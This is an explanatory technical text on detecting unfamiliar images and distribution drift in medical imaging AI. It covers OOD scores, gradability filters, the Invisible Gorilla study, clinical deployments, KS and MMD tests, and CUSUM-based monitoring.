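*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that chest X-rays and photographs of the outside of the eye can end up in fundus software by accident, and suggests that they may be fairly easy to tell apart from fundus photographs. Subtler mix-ups are harder to detect. In fetal ultrasound, *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) separates quality problems, such as blur, from "off-plane" images, which show the wrong slice of the anatomy and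 may be sharp.

### How a quality filter works

To build a quality filter, specialists sort several thousand images into "gradable" and "ungradable", and developers train a classifier on them. For each new image, the classifier computes a logit and converts it into a probability that a specialist could grade the image. A logit of 1.4 gives 0.80, so the image passes if the threshold is 0.7 and fails if it is 0.9. If an image fails, staff can take another photograph, widen the patient's pupils with drops or send the image to a person. Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, built such a filter for handheld cameras used without drops. These cameras often fail to produce a gradable photograph.

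The specialists' labels are themselves uncertain. In Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, two experienced checkers agreed on whether a photograph was gradable 89.2% of the time. But the study's agreement statistic implies that they would have agreed on about 77% of the photographs by chance, because most were gradable.

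Whether an image is usable also depends on the condition being assessed. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), eye specialists reviewed 4,537 fundus photographs and found 13.1% too poor for grading diabetic retinopathy and 18.1% too poor for judging macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

A quality filter is also a trained model, so it can give a meaningless score to an image unlike those it learned from. Asking the main model to judge quality is no safer, since the VLMs tested by Cheng and colleagues flagged fewer than a fifth of scans with strong artefacts.

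### Four OOD scores

An OOD filter computes a score for each image and rejects those beyond a cut-off. Two common scores use the model's logits. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the model's preferred answer, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. The energy score adds up the exponentials of the logits without converting them into probabilities, and a high value suggests an unfamiliar image. If $z_k$ is the logit for answer $k$, then

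$$\text{MSP} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Suppose a model gives one photograph logits of 8 for "healthy" and 4 for "diseased", and another logits of 3 and −1. MSP is 0.982 for both, because it depends only on the gap between the logits. The energies are −8.02 and −3.02, so the second photograph counts as less familiar by its energy score. Networks often give smaller logits to images that lack the features they learned, but a faint case of a familiar disease can also produce small logits.

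The other two scores use the image's representation, $h$. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $h$ is from the average representation $\mu_c$ of the training images with answer $c$, for whichever answer is closest. It counts a difference for less in directions where the training images vary a lot, which the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records. The nearest-neighbour score is the ordinary distance from $h$ to $h_{(k)}$, the $k$-th closest training image:

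$$D = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}, \qquad d_k = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

For example, suppose each image is represented by two independent numbers, and the training images form a single group with an average of (0, 0). The first number has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. An image at (10, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 10/10 = 1, while an image at (0, 4) has a distance of 4/1 = 4. The second image counts as less familiar, even though it is closer to the average in straight-line distance.

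For the nearest-neighbour score, suppose the three training images closest to (0, 4) are at (0, 1), (2, 0) and (−3, 0). Their distances are 3, about 4.5 and 5, so with $k = 3$ the score is 5.

Developers can't collect every kind of unfamiliar image in advance, so they usually choose the filter's cut-off using familiar ones, for instance to keep 95% of them. This can cause many false rejections. If a clinic takes 1,000 photographs a day and five are unfamiliar, a filter with this cut-off that catches four of the five will also reject about 50 ordinary photographs.

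### Why a network can be confident about an image it can't read

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the answers a model was trained to give. Unless those answers include "none of these", the model has to divide all of the probability among specific answers, even for a blank image.

Large numbers in the representation can also raise confidence without adding evidence. When a model chooses between two answers, a gap of 2 between the logits gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.88. If glare doubles every number in the representation, the gap grows to about 4 and the probability to 0.98. A model can also learn to use darkness as a shortcut if most of the dark photographs in its training set came from healthy eyes. It may then label an almost black photograph healthy with high confidence.

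Some real artefacts also produced logits as large as those for ordinary images in an earlier comparison of images with and without artefacts, which Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They argue that a filter should reject an image whose artefact hides the evidence, even if the model's answer is correct, because the model was right by coincidence.

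Confidence is therefore a poor guide to familiarity. A borderline case of mild disease can leave a model uncertain even when the photograph is ordinary. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance between representations is also a poor guide. A strange image can end up close to familiar ones if the network learned only the features that separate the classes it was trained on. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more training data did not fix these problems.

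### The Invisible Gorilla study

In February 2026, Anthony and colleagues reported testing 40 OOD methods on seven benchmarks made from skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of factory parts. Most methods did worse at detecting an artefact when its colour or brightness differed from that of the region of interest, the part of the image that matters for the answer. This is surprising, because an artefact that blends in with a skin lesion should be harder to detect. The researchers named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts and often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

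For the skin tests, the team trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign lesions, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested the filters on photographs with ink or charts. Skin lesions are reddish brown on average, so the team classed red ink as similar to the lesions and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. The table shows how many marked photographs passed under three of the scores when the cut-off kept 80% of the unmarked ones.

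| Score | Similar ink | Dissimilar ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52% | 52% | 73% | 75% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 54% | 64% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 24% | 57% | 10% | 11% |

MSP performs similarly on both ink colours, but only because it misses about half of the marked photographs in each group. Across both real skin benchmarks, AUC fell by an average of 7.1 points for representation-based methods and 1.5 points for output-based methods. The missed artefacts also affected diagnosis, with purple ink lowering the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9.

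The size of the effect is uncertain. In the study's main result, the Mahalanobis score's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, but only 22 photographs had red ink. Anthony and colleagues repeated the test with 25 trained models, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain the result, but they used the same photographs each time. The chart test had about 2,100 photographs and showed a much smaller gap. The metal-nut test adds little evidence, because it had only eight pictures with blue ink and eight with black, and the two inks were almost equally far from the nuts' own colour.

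Two experiments provide better evidence that the effect is real. In the first, the researchers recoloured the charts digitally, and most methods detected lesion-coloured charts better than black ones. In the second, they trained models to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and then added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, by 6.3% in AUC. After the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the models, it detected dark squares better, by 4.3%.

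The proposed cause is the weighting in the Mahalanobis score. In the earlier example, a shift of 10 along the first number added only 1 to the distance, because the training images varied so much in that direction. Anthony and colleagues found that the directions most sensitive to an artefact's colour tended to have high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47), so a large change in colour may barely raise the score. This explanation applies less directly to the nearest-neighbour score, which doesn't divide by the variance.

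The remedy removes those directions before calculating the score. The team found the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar artefacts, put them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and computed

$$h_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,h$$

They chose the directions using colour charts and tested the result on ink. This narrowed the gap for several but not all methods, and took almost no extra computing time. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, and heavy variation lowered the classifier's own accuracy by 5.5 points.

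The correction still requires examples of artefacts in several colours, so it may not help with unanticipated kinds of artefact. The study's scores are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings for each artefact after seeing the results, which a hospital can't do for an artefact it hasn't encountered.

### Choosing a rejection threshold

A stricter filter makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves more images for people to review. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 photographs, and the model is right on 95% of the 700 good-quality ones, 85% of the 200 fair ones and 60% of the 100 poor ones.

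| Filter | Sent to a person | Accuracy on accepted photographs | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 89.5% | 105 |
| Reject poor | 100 | 92.8% | 65 |
| Reject poor and fair | 300 | 95.0% | 35 |

Rejecting the poor photographs prevents 40 wrong answers and requires 2.5 human reviews for each error prevented. Also rejecting the fair ones prevents another 30, but requires 6.7 reviews for each. A clinic with a specialist on site might accept the extra reviews, while one with a ten-week waiting list might not. A car can't wait for a specialist to review an image, so its equivalent of a rejection is an alert to the driver, such as Tesla's visibility warning.

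A program can be accurate on the images it accepts and still give many patients no result. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared two commercial programs on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, using photographs taken without pupil-dilating drops. An ophthalmologist also examined every patient. One program, IDx-DR, rejected the images of 25.5% of patients because of their quality, and another 7.8% of patients lacked the photographs it needed. Among the patients whose images it accepted, it detected 90% of those with more than mild retinopathy. Counting patients without a result as missed lowers that figure to 53%.

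Patients without a result aren't missed if they see an ophthalmologist. Poschkamp and colleagues calculated what would happen if all of these patients saw one, along with everyone whose result called for a referral. The other program, RetCAD, also scores poor photographs.

| Program | Patients referred | Severe cases missed | Moderate cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 2 | 16 |
| RetCAD, manufacturer's threshold | 369 | 13 | 67 |
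| RetCAD, lower disease threshold | 766 | 2 | 13 |

With a lower threshold for suspected disease, RetCAD matched IDx-DR on severe cases with 134 fewer referrals. A clinic can therefore sometimes lower the disease threshold instead of rejecting more images. But the researchers chose the lower threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so RetCAD would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

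### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Google's early use of a diabetic-retinopathy system in Thailand showed how much rejecting a photograph can burden patients. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses using the system at 11 clinics. Before it was introduced, nurses sent photographs to a specialist and could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The system could in principle give one within ten minutes, but its developers had designed it to reject photographs below a set quality.

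Google's medical AI rejected more than a fifth of the eye photographs it was given, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Pupils shrink in bright surroundings, which leaves parts of the picture dark. In the Danish study by Krogh and colleagues, staff darkened the room and waited at least 20 seconds after each flash before taking the next photograph.

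Thai patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who couldn't take time off work or didn't have a car. Some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and they spent time retaking or editing them. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that slow internet connections added to the delays, with each upload taking 60 to 90 seconds.

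*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team then changed the procedure. Eye specialists began to review the rejected photographs alongside the patients' medical records, and patients no longer got an automatic referral. This kept the strict filter but spared some patients an unnecessary trip.

The nurses may have been wrong about some of the photographs. In an earlier Thai comparison, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), experts reviewed a sample of images where the algorithm and a local grader disagreed about whether the image could be graded. The experts agreed with the algorithm on 70.9% of them.

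### Later deployments

Google and its partners have since expanded the programme. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports over a million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at nine Thai primary-care sites in which the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases. The sites referred 31.5% of patients for suspected disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight.

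Refusals remained common in India, where the system refused 20.9% of photographs in the sample that Brant and colleagues drew from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. Specialists refused 13.1%. Staff could take up to three photographs of each eye and used drops if all of them failed, so hurried photography can't fully explain the refusals. The system refused 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that older patients more often have cloudy lenses or pupils that don't open fully. The developers had set the filter to favour diagnostic accuracy, and a hospital could in principle choose a different setting.

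The share of images rejected as ungradable varies widely between products and clinics. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable in several deployments. In another deployment, the software rejected 36% and the ophthalmologist 16%.

A low refusal rate can mean that the filter isn't working. In the Danish study, the software (an older kind of classifier, not a neural network) didn't flag any photographs as poor, while human checkers judged 18.6% ungradable. Removing those photographs raised the software's sensitivity from 73.7% (14 of 19 diseased images) to 80.0% (12 of 15), but this excluded only four diseased images, two that the software had missed and two that it had detected.

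In a 2025 Indian study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, the software accepted 99.5% of photographs. Human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, but the software rejected only four of those. It accepted the photographs of all 21 ungradable eyes that had cataracts.

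## Detecting change in a stream of images

A filter that scores images one at a time can miss a change that affects all of them slightly. If a software update makes every X-ray a little sharper, each one may still look ordinary, but a month of them will differ as a group from a month of older ones. Drift detection compares groups of images to find such differences. It needs no labels, which helps because a hospital may not learn the true diagnosis for weeks. However, an alarm alone doesn't show that the model has become less accurate.

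### The procedure

To monitor a model, a hospital takes five steps:

1. It chooses a reference set, ideally images on which someone has already measured the model's accuracy.
2. It chooses what to compare, such as pixels, scanner metadata, representations or the model's outputs.
3. It collects a window of new images, such as those from the last 30 days.
4. It computes a distance between the window and the reference set.
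5. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit.

What the hospital compares determines which changes it can find.

| Compared | Changes it can reveal | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | Brighter or flatter images | Most changes in content |
| Scanner metadata | A new machine, a different view, older patients | A worn detector that nobody recorded |
| Representations | Changes in appearance | Features the network learned to ignore |
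| Model outputs | Anything that shifts the scores | Anything that leaves the scores alone |

Simple pixel statistics are often too crude. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, found that averages, spread and texture couldn't separate chest X-rays from other medical images. Learned representations vary in quality too. In the same study, an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it, flagged 1.4% of the CT slices that showed the body from the wrong angle. A classifier's representation flagged 98%, though that classifier had trained on examples of the wrong angles.

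### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

Suppose the hospital compares its model's pneumonia scores. For any score $s$, let $F_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the share of reference images that score $s$ or less, and $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ the same share for the new images. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_s \left| F_{\text{ref}}(s) - F_{\text{new}}(s) \right|$$

If the gap is widest at a score of 0.2, where the shares are 60% and 54%, then $D$ is 0.06. With $n$ images in each group, chance alone produces a gap larger than about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.086 for 500 images and 0.030 for 4,000, so a gap of 0.06 raises an alarm only with 4,000 images per group.

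Most models have several outputs to test. With 14 independent outputs and a 5% false-alarm risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the hospital raises an alarm only if some output has a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed) below 0.05/14, or 0.0036. For 4,000 images, this raises the limit on $D$ from 0.030 to 0.040. The correction is also valid when the outputs are correlated, but it is then stricter than necessary.

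### Maximum mean discrepancy

Testing each number separately can miss a change in how the numbers go together. Two features that used to rise and fall together might stop doing so, while each keeps the same distribution as before. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole representations instead. It measures the similarity of two images with a kernel, $\kappa(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x-x' \rVert^2/\sigma}$, which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. For $m$ reference images $x_i$ and $n$ new images $x'_i$,

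$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i \neq j}\kappa(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i \neq j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j)$$

The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. For example, suppose the reference images have the values 0 and 1 and the new ones have 3 and 4. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the median distance between points, which is 2.5 here. The similarity within each group is then 0.67, the average similarity between the groups is 0.065, and MMD² is 1.21.

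A permutation test checks whether 1.21 is large by pooling the images, splitting them randomly into two groups, and recomputing the value. The p-value is the share of splits that give a value at least as high as the original grouping does. Four images can be split in six ways, and two of them (the original grouping and the same grouping with the labels swapped) give 1.21, so the p-value is 0.33. With two images per group, even completely separate groups are therefore weak evidence. With four images per group, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.03.

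### Black-box shift detection

Black-box shift detection runs two groups of images through the deployed classifier and tests whether its outputs differ between the groups. A hospital can use it on a commercial product without access to the underlying network.

Lipton and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 for prevalence shift. The earlier classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, so if the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 10% to 20%, the share it flags rises from 17% to 24%. The method would fail for a classifier that flagged both groups equally often, because the flagged share would not change with prevalence.

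In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested whether the idea works for other kinds of shift. They applied ten kinds to test sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, including adding noise, rotating and zooming the images, removing some of the zeros, and altering images to fool the classifier. The table shows how often several methods detected a shift with different numbers of new images.

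| Compared | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder's representation | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Output of a second classifier, trained to tell new images from old | Better than guessing? | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

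The classifier's probabilities worked best overall for detecting shift, even though many of the shifts were not changes in prevalence. Separate tests with the Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers. They didn't run MMD on 10,000 images because it compares every image with every other.

Small shifts were hard to detect at any sample size. With 10,000 images, the best method detected every large shift but only 54% of small ones. Shifts that affected fewer of the images were also harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the method detected 84% of shifts that altered every image and 54% of those that altered a tenth of them. Rabanser and colleagues averaged over only five random splits, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

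The second classifier needs many images, but it can also rank the new images by how different they look, so staff can check the most different ones first. The team's detector unexpectedly found a difference between the training and test sets of MNIST, the digit collection, and the classifier helped them trace it to the sixes in the training set, which lean slightly to the right.

### Control charts and CUSUM

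A two-sample test checks a single window of images, whereas a hospital has to keep checking for years. Factories have the same problem and use control charts, which plot a summary of each batch and mark the limits of normal variation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) applies the idea to medical AI. It separates ordinary day-to-day differences (common-cause variation) from changes such as the effect of a new scanner (special-cause variation), and only the latter should raise an alarm.

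The simplest chart raises an alarm when a batch average is more than three standard deviations from normal. It ignores earlier batches, so it is slow to find a small, lasting change. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. Write $z_i$ for the average of batch $i$, measured in standard deviations from the normal average. The chart keeps one total for increases and one for decreases:

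$$S_i^+ = \max(0,\ S_{i-1}^+ + z_i - k), \qquad S_i^- = \max(0,\ S_{i-1}^- - z_i - k)$$

An alarm sounds when either total exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ pulls both totals back towards zero, so ordinary variation rarely builds up. The best allowance is half the change the hospital most wants to detect.

The example below uses an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4. After batch 3, the true average rises by one standard deviation.

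| Batch | $z$ | Total for increases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 11 | 1.6 | 4.4 (alarm) |

The alarm comes eight batches after the change, although no single batch is two standard deviations from normal. The chart can also be used to estimate when the change began. In the lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) uses the batch after the chart's last zero as the estimate, which here correctly gives batch 4.

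The statistical software company SAS publishes average waiting times for CUSUM charts, and the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives them for the three-standard-deviation chart.

| True change (standard deviations) | CUSUM, limit 4 | CUSUM, limit 5 | Three-standard-deviation chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 168 batches | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 | 155 |
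| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM is much faster for small changes, and the simple chart is slightly faster for very large ones, so factories often run both.

The standard deviations in the table are for batch averages, so they shrink as batches grow. Suppose a new scanner raises the average score by a tenth of the standard deviation of individual images. For a clinic that takes 100 images a day, this is one standard deviation of the daily average, and an alarm takes about 8 days to go off. At 25 images a day, the same change is half a standard deviation and the alarm takes about 27 days, while at 400 images a day it takes about 3 days.

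### False alarms from repeated testing

A hospital that runs a test on new images every day at the 5% level can expect about 18 false alarms a year, with a 79% chance of at least one in the first 30 days. If each test instead covers the last 30 days, consecutive windows share most of their images, so false alarms tend to come in runs that look like a real, lasting change. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests works poorly because monitoring has no fixed end, and a year of daily tests would already lower the threshold for each p-value to 0.00014.

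Sequential tests are designed for data that is checked repeatedly. After each batch, the sequential probability ratio test computes how much more likely the data so far would be if a change of a given size had occurred than if nothing had changed. CUSUM is closely related, as Bourazas shows. For a change of one standard deviation, the logarithm of this ratio for a single batch is $z - 0.5$, which is the amount the chart adds. The total of 4.4 in the example means that batches 4 to 11 are about 81 times as likely under the change as under no change. Unlike the sequential probability ratio test, CUSUM restarts whenever its total would drop below zero, so a year of normal images can't outweigh the evidence of a change that began last week.

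With daily batches, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm about every five and a half months, which one person could investigate. A hospital that runs 20 independent charts would get one about every eight days. Raising the limit to 5 increases the hospital's interval to 23 days and delays detection of a one-standard-deviation change by only two batches.

These figures assume that one day's average doesn't help predict the next, which is doubtful in a hospital. A flu outbreak that raises pneumonia scores on Monday will probably raise them on Tuesday too. In one of the lecture's examples, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 batches gave one every 38 when consecutive values had a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each value from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors instead.

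### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a large natural example of drift, which researchers usually have to create artificially. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The images date from 2016 to 2020, so they cover the arrival of COVID-19.

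The team fine-tuned a classifier for 14 findings on 10,000 images from early 2016, and used software to extract the ground-truth labels from radiologists' reports. They compared three drift detectors, all of which used MMD with a permutation test. The first used an autoencoder's representation of each image, the second used the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third combined the two.

The COVID-19 experiment used 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between them, and moved both periods forward through the data. When lockdowns left too few X-rays, it used longer periods to get enough images. The joint detector raised an alarm after COVID-19 arrived and another after the first wave ended, both with a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the findings it predicts, barely changed.

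The change was obvious to radiologists. Hazy patches in both lungs, which had been uncommon, became frequent, and fewer patients came in with other conditions. The second alarm makes sense because the reference images had also changed, so once the wave had passed, the detector was comparing ordinary X-rays with pandemic ones.

COVID-19 wasn't one of the classifier's 14 findings, so the classifier couldn't identify it, and the AUC couldn't reflect that failure. The flat AUC therefore doesn't show that the classifier handled COVID-19 well. Kore and colleagues also didn't correct for repeated testing. The experiment shows that these methods can detect a dramatic change, but not how reliably, because it covered one pandemic and didn't count false alarms.

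The same team then tested smaller changes by comparing two groups of 4,000 images and replacing between 5% and 50% of the second group with images of one kind of patient. Replacing 5% with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. Young patients made up 6% of the data and older ones 62%, so these replacements raised their shares by about 5 and 11 percentage points, to about 11% and 73%. The researchers don't know why the detector was more sensitive to young patients, and they warn that such a detector could protect some groups of patients less well than others.

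The number of images mattered a lot when the team added male patients. With 500 images in each group, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when men replaced half of the second group. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once men replaced 40%. If half of the patients were initially men, replacing 40% would raise the share of men to 70%, so even the larger sample missed fairly big changes. The COVID-19 experiment succeeded with 500 images, probably because the pandemic changed the lungs on the X-rays much more than a different mix of men and women would.

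### How long a clinic has to wait

The Mississauga data average 131 usable X-rays a day. The table shows how long that hospital system and two hypothetical smaller services would take to collect each of the two sample sizes.

| Service | Images a day | Time to collect 500 | Time to collect 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississauga hospital system | 131 | 4 days | 1 month |
| Small clinic | 10 | 50 days | 13 months |
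| Specialist heart MRI service | 2 | 8 months | 5.5 years |

A small clinic that waits for 4,000 images could use a badly affected model for over a year before its first test. It can test smaller windows more often, but will then detect only large changes. Clinics with the same scanner and software could pool their results, although averaging over several clinics would make a fault at one of them harder to detect.

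A moving window adds a further delay. Three days after a sudden change, only a tenth of the images in a 30-day window date from after the change. At that proportion, the best method in the digit and photograph tests detected only about half of the shifts, even with 1,000 images. A shorter window fills with new images faster but contains fewer images in total.

### CheXstray

Hospitals can monitor many measurements at once, but dozens of separate alarms would be hard to manage. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) combined the measurements into one score for a chest X-ray classifier. The study used PadChest, the Spanish collection introduced earlier, because it keeps the order in which patients had their X-rays. The reference set was 15,267 images from 2013, and the monitored stream was 11,509 images from 2014.

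Each day, the system compared exams from the previous 30 days with the reference set, using metadata such as age, view and machine manufacturer, an autoencoder's representation, and the classifier's outputs. It skipped windows with fewer than 150 exams. It measured distance with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for measurements such as age, and with a chi-squared statistic, which compares counts, for categories such as sex. The researchers ignored the p-values because they found them noisy.

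To combine distances on different scales, the system standardised each one against its normal range in 2013. If $d_i$ is today's distance for item $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of that distance over the 2013 windows, the similarity score is

$$C = -\sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{d_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

For example, if the distance for patient age is normally 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and today it is 0.08, age lowers the score by three times its weight $\alpha_i$. The weights were larger for distances that had correlated with AUC on labelled data from 2013, supplemented with images that the classifier handled badly. A hospital therefore needs some labelled images to set up the system, but not to run it.

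In one experiment, Soin and colleagues let side-view X-rays into a stream meant only for frontal ones, as might happen if the software that sorts images failed. AUC fell from above 0.90 to about 0.85, and the similarity score fell to about −4. When only side views remained, AUC was about 0.75 and the similarity score about −8. In another experiment, they added three X-rays of children for every X-ray of an adult and gave the system no metadata. The similarity score still fell sharply, and by more than expected from the drop in AUC.

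The researchers created all of these changes, and most were extreme. The untouched 2014 stream showed no visible drop in accuracy. The study therefore shows that the score responds to a large influx of the wrong images, but it provides little evidence about slow, natural drift.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Control charts have since moved from simulations towards hospital data. Zamzmi and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. From day 31, the share of CT slices from the wrong angle rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. A three-standard-deviation chart of the daily average raised its first alarm on day 34 and raised none on most later days. Averaging hides three or four odd images among a hundred, though a filter for single images would catch most of them.

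When CT scans, bone X-rays and other images that didn't belong entered a stream of chest X-rays, CUSUM raised an alarm on the first day of the change. It also quickly detected children's X-rays among adults', but it gave false alarms before the change. The team suggests this happened because some of the "children" were as old as 18 and looked like adults. However, the stream contained few or no children before the change, so their age can't fully explain the false alarms. The alarm limit may have been too low for this comparison.

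In *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) describe how a Dutch radiotherapy department used control charts to monitor software that outlines organs and tumours. They logged the software's outlines alongside those that clinicians used. Over six months, the charts flagged 93 outliers, 16 sudden shifts and one gradual drift, or about four alarms a week, most of them for single cases.

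In the most recent test, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, replayed past X-rays through two commercial chest X-ray products at two large National Health Service hospital trusts in the UK and monitored the results. Their CUSUM charts adjusted for patients' age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds of a positive result, the chart adds $\log\frac{2}{1+p}$ after a positive result and subtracts $\log(1+p)$ after a negative one, where $p$ is the expected probability of a positive. A positive adds 0.60 when $p$ is 0.1 but only 0.29 when $p$ is 0.5, because it is less surprising in the second case. An ageing population therefore doesn't raise an alarm just because older people have more findings.

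At the one trust with usable data, most findings stayed stable. One product reported one finding more often than expected and two others less often, and the other product reported one finding more often. Some or all of these four alarms could be false. The team simulated 5,000 runs per finding to set limits with a 5% false-alarm risk, but did not correct for the number of charts. If the two products reported 40 findings between them, each with one chart for increases and one for decreases, chance alone would produce about four alarms.

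The system also flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, most of them for real problems such as poor positioning. The count means little, because the method set its cut-off so that slightly under a tenth of those images would exceed it.

### Slow drift, seasons and stale reference sets

A reference set that moves with time can hide slow drift. Suppose a scanner's detector ages and shifts a score by 0.02 standard deviations each month. In a comparison like the one in Mississauga, with two months between the centres of the periods, the shift would always be 0.04. The resulting Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of about 0.016 is below the limit even with 4,000 images in each group, so the drift could continue for years without a reliable alarm. With a fixed reference set, the gap would keep growing and reach the limit after about four months with 4,000 images in each group, or about 11 months with 500.

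CUSUM also needs a fixed normal average to do this. At 100 images a day, the same drift would exceed an allowance of 0.5 after two and a half months and would usually trigger an alarm within about five more weeks.

Seasons cause the opposite problem, an alarm for a change that happens every year. Pneumonia is more common in winter, so a January window will differ from a reference set collected in July. A reference set that covers a whole year helps, but January still differs from the yearly average. Soin and colleagues partly allowed for this by standardising each distance against 30-day windows from all of 2013, so that the normal range includes seasonal swings. This widens the range, so a real change as large as those swings could go unnoticed.

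A hospital could instead compare each January with earlier Januaries. This keeps the test sensitive, but it requires at least a year of data, and one unusual winter would distort the next year's comparison. Adjusting for patients' characteristics only partly solves the problem. The charts at the UK trusts adjusted for age and sex but not for season, so a winter rise in lung infections could have looked like a product starting to over-report.

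A fixed reference set eventually goes out of date. After a hospital replaces a scanner, every new window will differ from the old images, and the constant alarm will hide any further change. The hospital then needs a new reference set from the new scanner, but it should first check the model's accuracy on those images. Otherwise it could accept a faulty scanner's images as normal. Updating the set automatically each month avoids the constant alarm but hides slow drift, because the reference images drift too. Comparing each window with both the last checked set and images from recent months detects slow and sudden changes, but causes more false alarms.

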